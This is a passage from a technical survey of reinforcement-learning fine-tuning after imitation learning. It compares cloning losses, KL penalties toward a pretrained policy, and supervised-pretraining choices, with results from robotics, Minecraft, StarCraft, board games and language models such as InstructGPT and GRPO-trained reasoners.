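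Further experiments removed each part of the method in turn. Without the cloning loss, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks, even though the demonstrations were still in its replay buffer. With four blocks and a reward for each one placed, the agent without the cloning loss never completed the tower. It learned to place one more block and then stop, because continuing risked knocking down blocks that already earned reward, whereas the agent with the cloning loss kept stacking.

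Removing only the filter slowed learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers. Nair and colleagues suggest that the more frequent rewards in the taller-tower tasks made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, so the demonstrations' flaws did less harm. They ran each version five times with three blocks, but only twice with four or five blocks. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the cloning loss than for the filter.

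The filter also depends on the critic it is supposed to complement. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. An overrated action then switches off the cloning loss in the states where the agent needs correcting. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) modifies the filter to drop a demonstration only when the critic rates the agent's action higher than the demonstrated one by some margin. This keeps more demonstrations, including some that the agent has slightly improved on.

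### Cycle-of-Learning: the same loss in both stages

Goecks and colleagues kept the cloning loss throughout training, without decay or a filter. Their method, Cycle-of-Learning, trains an actor and a critic on the sum of a cloning loss, a loss that favours actions to which the critic assigns high values, a one-step TD loss and a penalty on large weights. It uses the same sum for pretraining and reward fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a quarter of each batch comes from human demonstrations.

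The table gives average rewards over all of fine-tuning in a lunar landing task, except for the cloning-only figure, which comes from 100 test episodes.

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cycle-of-Learning | 262 |
| No pretraining | 253 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 153 |
| DAPG | 128 |
| Cloning alone | −49 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | −57 |
| No cloning loss in either stage | −106 |

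Pretraining by cloning and then switching to ordinary reinforcement learning was no better on average than cloning alone. But that agent also started fine-tuning without a pretrained critic and didn't have the fixed share of demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to the missing imitation loss alone.

The version without a cloning loss is more informative because it kept the critic pretraining and the demonstrations. It matched the full method within the first few hundred thousand steps, then deteriorated and suddenly collapsed several times. In this experiment, the cloning loss mattered most for keeping performance stable after the agent became competent, which is when DAPG's term has nearly vanished. There were only three training runs, and results without the loss varied enormously between them.

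Without pretraining, the full method started badly but caught up, so the combination of demonstrations and a continuing cloning loss mattered more in the long run than pretraining. DAPG's average was lower partly because the average covers all of training and DAPG learned more slowly. In a simulated drone landing task, DAPG ended at a similar level to Cycle-of-Learning.

### Stopping a collapse in Minecraft

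Training can protect a cloned policy without an explicit loss on the demonstrations. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) trained agents for a 2019 competition to work towards mining a diamond. The agents cloned human play and then practised for 8 million frames. Later items on the way to the diamond earned exponentially more reward.

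Scheller and colleagues fine-tuned with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that caps importance weights so that it can learn from slightly old data. The average score fell from 16.2 to 2.9. The agents got better at the early steps but completed the later ones much less often. They rarely reached those later steps, so this was the same kind of forgetting as in NetHack and in VPT, a subsequent Minecraft agent.

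| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 16.2 |
| IMPALA | 2.9 |
| IMPALA with replay | 9.6 |
| Replay and a separate critic | 15.7 |
| Replay, separate critic and advantage clipping | 27.1 |
| Replay, separate critic and CLEAR | 37.5 |
| All four measures | 39.9 |

Replay let the agents reuse their own earlier games. The critic had its own network, so its errors no longer changed the policy's weights, and only the critic trained for the first 500,000 frames. These two measures brought the score back roughly to where it had started.

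Advantage clipping replaces $A$ with $\max(A, 0)$ in the policy gradient, so the agent reinforces actions that do better than expected but never directly discourages those that do worse. The cloned policy's results varied widely, which made its value estimates unreliable. Clipping stopped a wrong estimate from suppressing a good action. CLEAR penalizes the policy and the critic when their outputs on a replayed step differ from those they gave when the agent first recorded it.

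None of these measures uses the human recordings during fine-tuning. CLEAR compares the agent with its own past behaviour, so it preserves demonstrated behaviour only if that behaviour appears in the stored games. That was enough for a large improvement here, but the human players averaged 1,004 points. The cloned policy had never learned most of their skill, and no penalty based on the agent's own games could teach it.

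### Robot models since 2025

Vision-language-action models learn from large-scale demonstrations, and recent methods for fine-tuning them on reward often keep a supervised loss term. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this term on ten simulated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 70%. PPO alone averaged 24%, with no successes on five tasks, and PPO with a cloning loss averaged 93%.

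Their loss is

$$L = \tanh\left(\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{\text{PPO}} + L_{BC}$$

where $t$ is the training step and $T$ is 40,000. DAPG fades out the demonstrations, whereas this method fades in the reward, so the critic has time to learn before it can affect the policy much. The cloning loss keeps its full weight, but the demonstrations change. Whenever the agent succeeds at least as quickly as the slowest original demonstration, that episode joins the set.

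In an object-pushing task, keeping the original demonstrations fixed gave only a marginal improvement, and adding the agent's own episodes without filtering them lowered performance by about 10%. Adding only selected episodes let the agent depart from its demonstrators' behaviour. When opening a window, for example, it reached directly for the handle instead of moving the arm up and then down, which nearly halved the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also clones both demonstrations and the robot's later successes.

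These results come from a small model, but Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA, kept its skills without a supervised term. Whether the term is needed may therefore depend on the size of the model and on how many of its weights can change.

*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained real robots with a weighted sum of a cloning loss and a critic-based loss in both stages. It lowered the cloning weight for reward fine-tuning but kept the loss to prevent sudden and unsafe changes in behaviour. Half of each batch came from the demonstration buffer, which also collected corrections from a human operator. Average success on eight tasks rose from 39% to 96%, with at most 90 minutes of training per task. Supervised training with human corrections reached 65%, so some of the gain came from the corrections.

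A supervised term can also preserve behaviour that reward training never exercises. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in a simulator while continuing to clone 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. On a real robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 64%, compared with 40% after supervised training on real and simulated data. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the rates were 66% and 46%. Removing the cloning loss during reinforcement learning substantially reduced success on a pick-and-place task. With no real demonstrations before or during reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in only 6% of trials. The reward and cloning gradients may conflict less here because they act on different states, the first on simulated images and the second on real ones.

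Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze the large model and trained a small actor to improve its proposed movements. The actor minimises

$$-Q(s,a) + \beta\,\|a - \tilde{a}\|^2$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the frozen model's proposal, or the human's action if an operator stepped in. The model can propose an action in any state, so this term isn't limited to recorded states. (It is a close relative of penalties for leaving the pretrained policy.) Success at installing a screw rose from 20% to 65%.

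When Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested the robot on plugging in an Ethernet cable, performance fell most without this term. Even with the term, tuning changed the robot's behaviour. The original model often touched the port, backed off and tried again, but the tuned robot pushed the plug in in one fluid motion. If the first attempt failed, it pressed and wiggled the connector, which no demonstrator had done. Half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration.

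## What does a penalty for leaving the pretrained policy preserve?

A KL penalty preserves the pretrained policy's preferences among actions that earn similar rewards, but a much larger reward for another action overrides them. The penalty acts only in the states where the designers compute it, so it may not protect skills that the agent uses in other states. It made a large difference in StarCraft and Minecraft, but OpenAI's InstructGPT needed a second training term to keep abilities that the penalty didn't protect. Many recent methods for training language models to reason omit the penalty.

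### The best policy under a penalty

Consider a single state in which action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, and write $\pi_0$ for the pretrained policy. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\pi(a)}$$

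The quantities $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$ don't usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two policies are identical, the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. It multiplies each action's pretrained probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for whole sequences of steps. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

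Suppose the pretrained policy takes the demonstrated action 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the alternative earns 1 more unit of reward. With $\beta = 1$, the alternative's weight grows by a factor of 2.72, from 0.1 to 0.27, so the demonstrated action's probability falls to $0.9/1.17$, or about 77%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148 and the probability falls to about 6%. The two actions are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.46.

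The best policy under the penalty changes the pretrained ratio between two options only if their rewards differ. If two openings in a game earn the same reward and the pretrained policy splits 60–40 between them, the best penalised policy keeps that split. Without a penalty, every split is equally good, so training may settle on one opening. The penalty can therefore preserve variety that doesn't affect the reward.

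Penalised reward training selects among actions the pretrained policy already takes, in the sense that one could also obtain $\pi_\beta$ without training, by drawing actions from that policy and discarding some of them. In the example with $\beta = 1$, one would keep every rival action but only 37% of the demonstrated ones.

In tasks with several steps, an action also affects later rewards and penalties. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) handles this with a Q-function that counts both. The best policy then has the same form, with this Q-value in place of the reward.

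The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training often stops earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has diverged by a set amount. In experiments it describes, models trained with the penalty earned more of the training reward at the same divergence, but no more of the true reward. They must still have learned a different policy from the models trained without it, since they earned more of the training reward.

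### Limits of the penalty

If the pretrained policy gives an action zero probability, $\pi_\beta$ does too, however high the reward. A neural network's softmax output is never exactly zero, but a very rare action can stay rare even if it earns more reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, an action that starts at one in a million and earns 1 more reward than the rest rises only to about 148 in a million. A smaller $\beta$ would raise its probability further, but the agent still has to try the action before it can learn that the reward is higher.

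The penalty also preserves probabilities rather than the demonstrator's intentions. The sentences "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one word. If the pretrained model gives "not" a probability of 10%, raising it to 50% adds the same penalty as an equal change between two harmless synonyms. The penalty doesn't depend on an action's consequences or on why the demonstrator avoided it.

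Finally, designers usually compute the penalty in states that the current policy visits. The penalty protects behaviour in other states only indirectly, through the network's shared weights. This is why the kickstarted NetHack agent came to struggle with Sokoban.

### The two directions of KL

The penalty above, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is averaged over the tuned policy's actions, so it is large when the tuned policy favours actions that the pretrained policy rarely takes, but only moderate when it abandons common ones. In the example, dropping the demonstrated action altogether would give a penalty of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.3$.

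The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, is averaged over the pretrained policy's actions and becomes infinite if $\pi$ drops any of them completely. It penalises new actions less. Moving half of all probability to an action the pretrained policy never takes gives a penalty of only $\log 2 = 0.69$, whereas the first direction gives an infinite one. Apart from a constant, this penalty is a behavioural cloning loss with the pretrained policy as the demonstrator.

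The table shows the demonstrated action's final probability under each penalty in the example with a reward gap of 1.

| $\beta$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000002 | 0.04 |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of the demonstrated action falls almost to zero under the first penalty, but only roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under the second. The second penalty is therefore better at keeping some probability on everything the pretrained policy did, including its mistakes. Kickstarting uses the second penalty, and InstructGPT uses the first.

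### AlphaStar

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, shows how much a penalty can add to pretraining. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then fine-tuned them on the strongest players' wins. These imitation agents ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%.

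During reward training, the agents were penalized whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues intended the penalty to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds air units and uses them naively. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of precise steps that make air units effective, so the agent has to retain the human strategies until it can use them well.

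They also rewarded their main agents for following strategies sampled from human games. A sampled strategy included the first 20 buildings and units a player made. Each type of reward for following it was active a quarter of the time.

To measure the value of the human data, they trained agents in a simpler setting with one map and one match-up. The table gives the agents' strength in Elo points, where a larger gap means more one-sided games.

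| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward training | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and sampled strategies | 1,540 |

Reward training that started from the imitation policy, with no penalty for leaving it, gained 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the unpenalized version. Most of the benefit of reward training in this setting therefore depended on keeping the policy close to human play throughout training.

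The Elo scores measure only strength, so they don't show how much human behaviour survived. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) followed AlphaStar's training set-up at a much smaller scale, generating games at about 1/73 of the speed. In several attempts, their main agent lost its variety and settled within days on one of two early attacks, despite having started from human games. They blamed insufficient exploration, so the result is better evidence about scale than about the penalty.

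Han and colleagues restored variety by cloning several specialists from different subsets of the human games and training them as opponents. In the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they also penalised each agent for moving away from the policy it had in the previous training period, about 12 hours earlier. Progress then sped up. But this kind of penalty keeps an agent close to its recent behaviour, which may already be far from the human games.

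### Video PreTraining

The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* is the clearest test of removing the penalty from an agent that has learned from demonstrations. Its kickstarting penalty started with a weight of 0.2, which was multiplied by 0.9995 after each training iteration. The weight halved about every 1,400 iterations and ended at 14% of its initial value after 4,000. The developers found that a high weight stopped the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect its skills. The decay was meant to protect those skills early in training and let the agent depart from them later.

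The penalty also replaced the entropy bonus that many agents use to encourage exploration. When the agent doesn't know which action is better, an entropy bonus favours random actions, whereas the penalty favours what a human player would probably do. Human-like actions are far more likely to make progress in a game where gathering one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions.

With the penalty, the agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players. Without it, the agent stalled at the early items, but forgetting may not be the only reason. At the usual learning rate, the unpenalised agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so the developers tried five rates and reported the best result, which came from a rate almost seven times lower. They suspected that the penalty prevents overly large policy changes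 while the value estimates are still untrained, so some of its benefit may come from stability rather than from remembering later skills. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The same experiments show that a penalty can't supply a skill the pretrained policy hardly has. An agent that started from the general model, trained on about 70,000 hours of online video, learned to mine iron ore and craft furnaces but never to smelt iron. The developers think the original model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The agent that reached diamonds had first been trained further to imitate videos of the early game. The direction of KL used here would have allowed smelting, but the reward could reinforce it only after the agent had done it.

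### Human-like play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

AlphaStar and VPT measured success. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) also measured resemblance to people. They left the imitation network's weights unchanged and searched for better moves, with a penalty for departing from the network's choices. Their results therefore concern the penalised objective without the complications of fine-tuning.

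In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used AlphaGo's kind of search, which gives a move a larger exploration bonus when the policy network assigns it a higher probability. They explain that this search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, even though the program never computes the penalty. Increasing the bonus pulls the search more strongly towards the imitation policy.

The search could make the programs both stronger and more human-like. In chess, the network trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. The search predicted 54.3% with a moderate pull, but only 52.4% with the weakest pull tested. In Go, the network predicted 57.8% of professional moves, while the search predicted 58.5% with the same moderate pull and 57.1% with the weakest. Some versions that beat the original network in over 90% of games still predicted human moves better than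 it did.

This is possible because human players look ahead, and an imitation network that chooses moves without search cannot fully reproduce the results. The gain in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points for players rated about 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated about 1900, which fits with stronger players planning more. Departing from the pretrained policy can therefore bring an agent closer to the demonstrator.

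For Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances in which players move simultaneously, they used an explicit penalty, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. Two earlier agents trained by self-play reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

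They also proved that the divergence from the imitation policy can't exceed about $D/\lambda$ in the long run, where $D$ is an upper limit on the reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The agent could always copy the imitation policy and incur no penalty, so it never gains by incurring a penalty larger than the largest possible reward. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the bound on divergence. They used the opposite direction of KL from the one implicit in the chess and Go search, but didn't find the choice critical for their purposes.

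### InstructGPT

In language models, the behaviour worth protecting may have come from the demonstrations or from the much larger body of text that the model learned from earlier. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a separate term for each. They started with GPT-3, fine-tuned it on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts, and then rewarded it according to a model of human preferences. They maximised

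$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

In the first part, $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $\pi_0$ is the supervised model. The log-ratio is a sum over the tokens of the response, and averaging it over the model's own responses gives the KL divergence. The second part continues training the model to predict text from $D_{\text{pre}}$, GPT-3's original training data. This helps the model retain general language abilities but doesn't teach it the demonstrated responses.

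Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. People rated the responses best when the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, was around 0.01 to 0.02, and gave poor ratings at both 0 and 2. With $\beta = 0.02$, a gain of 1 in reward offsets the penalty for up to 50 units of divergence, or half a unit per token in a 100-token response, which leaves room for large changes. They didn't measure how much of the demonstrated responses survived.

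The penalty was not enough to preserve performance on public language tests. The table gives results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) with a few examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reward training with KL penalty | With pretraining gradients too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
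| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The penalty discouraged the model from moving away from the supervised model, but the model still scored well below the supervised one on three of the four tests. Adding pretraining gradients recovered most or all of the lost performance and had little effect on how much people liked the responses.

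Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger penalty could replace the pretraining gradients. Using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and no pretraining gradients, they measured divergence from the original GPT model and raised $\beta$ a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward dropped sharply. Adding enough of the pretraining gradients reversed the losses with only a small drop in reward.

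The difference probably comes from the text each term is computed on. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, most of which asked for things like stories and ideas. A higher $\beta$ keeps the models closer together on those prompts but doesn't train the model on reading comprehension or translation. The pretraining gradients use a far wider range of text, so they protect abilities that the customers' prompts rarely require. Rehearsal has a similar advantage over kickstarting when an agent doesn't visit the states where it needs a skill.

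The choice of reference model matters too. In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the SQuAD score from 58.9 to 46.6. A penalty for leaving the supervised model could at best preserve that lower score.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Since 2025, many recipes for training language models to reason have set $\beta$ to zero. The paper on DAPO, a recipe from ByteDance, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. The paper on Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, argues that a learned reward model may be accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, but a program that checks answers to mathematics problems remains accurate however much the model changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed to run the reference model.

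These are good reasons to expect higher scores, but they don't address what happens to earlier behaviour. Both teams evaluated their models on mathematics, so their results can't show whether other abilities suffered. InstructGPT's poor ratings at $\beta = 0$ are evidence that removing the penalty does harm, but that evidence applies only to training with a learned reward.

The formula implies that removing the penalty could reduce the variety of a model's solutions even when the checker is perfect. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the best penalised policy keeps the correct solutions in their pretrained proportions. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes many different ones. An unpenalised model won't necessarily lose its variety, though, because on-policy training may stay fairly close to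 its starting point anyway.

NVIDIA's developers kept the penalty in ProRL, another 2025 recipe. They argued that the case for dropping it applies mainly to models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent chains of reasoning. But they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. This can keep training stable while the demonstrated behaviour gradually disappears, as with the StarCraft agents tied to their own recent versions.

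## Does better imitation give reward training a better start?

A policy that imitates its demonstrations more closely, or scores higher before reward fine-tuning, won't necessarily score higher afterwards. Reward fine-tuning can strengthen only actions the policy sometimes takes, and closely fitting a limited dataset removes some actions the policy may need. More supervised training can still help a great deal, especially if the model can barely do the task and the dataset is large.

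### What five demonstrations can miss

Suppose the demonstrator takes a needed action 10% of the time in a certain state, and the dataset contains five visits to that state. The probability that the action is missing from all five is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. If that happens, a policy that exactly reproduces the recorded frequencies gives the action a probability of zero, so the agent never tries it. Even at a probability of 0.0001, the agent would need an average of 10,000 visits to the state to try the action once.

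Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, express coverage as a number. A policy $\pi$ covers the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$ with parameter $c$ if, for every state and action,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge c\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$$

With $c = 0.1$, the agent may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a given action. Behavioural cloning can provably fail to provide any useful coverage. In the task constructed for the proof, if the dataset is too small, the cloned policy lacks a needed action at least half the time, and no amount of practice with that policy can reliably make up for the missing action. In tasks like this one, the agent can't match the demonstrator without good coverage, though good coverage doesn't guarantee improvement.

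### Modelling uncertainty about the demonstrator

The obvious remedy is to add random actions everywhere, but this also spoils behaviour that the policy has learned well. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. They treat all demonstrator policies as equally likely at first, then average over them in proportion to how well each explains the data. If there are $A$ actions and $n(s,a)$ counts how often action $a$ appears in state $s$, the result is

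$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a) + 1}{n(s) + A}$$

where $n(s)$ is the total number of visits to $s$. With two actions and five visits, the missed action gets a probability of 1/7, or 14%. If the demonstrator had taken the same action on all 500 visits to another state, the alternative there would get only 0.2%.

To preserve the pretrained score, the posterior method mixes a small share of this policy into the cloned one. With a 10% share, the agent tries the missed action with a probability of 1.4%, or about once in 70 visits. Replacing that share with uniformly random actions would raise the probability to 5%, but it would also cause more mistakes in well-known states. Over 100 states with 500 consistent recordings each, random actions would cause five mistakes on average, compared with 0.02 for the posterior method.

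For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a suitable mixture has the same guarantee on pretrained performance as cloning, up to a constant factor. The mixture's coverage parameter for the demonstrator's rarer actions is roughly $1/(A+H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. No method with that guarantee can do much better than $1/A$.

Robot movements are continuous and can't be counted, so Wagenmaker and colleagues train many networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. The researchers add more noise to the recorded actions where the networks disagree. They then pretrain a diffusion model to imitate the noisy recordings, which requires no rewards. A diffusion model resembles a flow model and can learn a wide spread of actions in one state and a narrow one in another.

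One study compared three kinds of pretraining on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After pretraining, the robot practised each task 2,000 times and used the results to train a critic. It then sampled several actions from the unchanged pretrained policy at each step and took the one with the highest value according to the critic.

| Pretraining | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
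| Behavioural cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The gains over ordinary cloning were smaller, between 2 and 13 percentage points, when a separate policy learned each of three tasks. The method also helped when a policy gradient changed the policy's weights. On one of those three tasks, the agent needed about half as much practice to reach 75% success.

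On a real robot arm, the ordinary and posterior policies were cloned from ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary policy had improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and the posterior policy from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, the ordinary policy improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior policy from 4 to 16. With so few trials, chance could account for some of these differences.

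To test where the benefit came from, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice data on a lifting task and another to propose actions for the critic to choose from afterwards. Success was 83% when the ordinary policy collected the data and the posterior policy proposed the actions, about the same as when the posterior policy did both. With the roles reversed, success was only 29%. At least on this task, the wider posterior policy helped by giving the critic better options rather than by exploring better.

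### Equal scores can hide different potential

A similar difficulty arises with language models. GRPO compares several responses to the same problem, so it learns nothing if they are all right or all wrong. Imagine two checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, that both average 50%. The first solves each problem on half its attempts, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With eight responses per problem, GRPO can learn from 99% of the problems with the first checkpoint and from none with the second.

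Real checkpoints are less extreme, but their supervised scores can still be poor predictors of the score after reward training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics. For the Llama 3 models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO. With a Mistral model, repeating the supervised examples up to four times kept raising the supervised score, but the final score stopped improving after two passes. Training only on the shortest solutions gave faster early gains than training on a random selection, but a lower final score.

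### Reweighting the supervised data

Judging a supervised loss by the model's score before reward training can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical reward fine-tuning in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, and the ranking changed substantially. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a loss that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability gave the best score before GRPO and the worst after it.

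They blame a mismatch between the recorded answers and the model's own. The answers come from another model and may continue in ways that the model in training would almost never reproduce. Learning how such an argument opens is of little use to a model that can't finish it. Their method, PEAR, therefore multiplies the supervised loss on token $t$ by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\mu(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

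where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answer, $T$ is the answer's length and $\gamma$ is 0.999. Suppose two tokens remain, to which the answer's author gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model in training gives 0.1 and 0.2. The weight is then about 0.03, so the current token hardly counts. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio and the final weight because long products are unstable.

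The table shows average success per attempt on five mathematics tests after GRPO.

| Model | Ordinary supervised start | PEAR start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 35% | 41% |

PEAR didn't always improve the score before GRPO. The rest of the answer matters when weighting a token. Using only each token's own ratio gave worse final results than ordinary supervised fine-tuning in three of four Qwen3 models. The large gain for the DeepSeek-distilled model is less typical, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to an especially large mismatch with the training data. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, that model ended at just 1% on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

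PEAR and posterior behavioural cloning need not conflict, because they address different requirements. A rare action helps only if the agent can both try it and complete the task afterwards. Posterior behavioural cloning addresses the first requirement by keeping actions that the demonstrations happened to miss, and PEAR addresses the second by playing down unlikely continuations.

### When supervised training goes on too long

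In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The longer training raised the model's success per attempt on the MATH-500 test from 15.2% to 15.8%, but lowered its success over many attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. It also lowered the average entropy of the model's next-token choices from 0.184 to 0.024.

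Liu and colleagues then applied GRPO. Each score below is the mean of two averages, one over five mathematics tests and one over three general tests.

| Starting checkpoint | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then the remedy | 5.4 | 17.5 |

They argue that the over-trained model had lost plasticity, meaning reward training could no longer change it effectively. Its gradients during GRPO were larger, but its weights moved less and its reward rose less. GRPO has no critic, so a bad critic can't explain the failure. A simpler explanation may be that the over-trained model's responses were so similar that GRPO had little to compare, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

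The remedy has two steps. The first averages the over-trained weights with those of the original model:

$$\theta = 0.5\,\theta_{\text{over-trained}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

The second finds the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfident choices and resets them to their original values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so it accounts for most of the recovery. The treated model had the lowest score before GRPO and the highest afterwards, but did no better on mathematics than the model stopped after 2 passes (19.7 against 20.0). The remedy is therefore most useful to someone who has an over-trained model and still has the original.

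Results on simulated customer-service tasks were mixed. After GRPO, an over-trained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for a moderately trained one and 77.0% with the remedy. On airline tasks, the over-trained model did best, at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained one and 17.5% with the remedy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the over-trained model as behind on both.

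### Supervised gains that persist

Gains made in supervised fine-tuning can also last. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts changes to the parts of each weight matrix that have the strongest effect. A singular value decomposition ranks the input and output directions of the original matrix $W_0$ by how much the matrix amplifies them. The method adds to the supervised loss

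$$\lambda \left\| U_k^\top (W - W_0)\, V_k \right\|_F^2$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ strongest output and input directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With $k = 768$, the model is still free to change in the remaining directions. Like elastic weight consolidation, the penalty protects what mattered before fine-tuning, but it doesn't require an estimate of each weight's importance.

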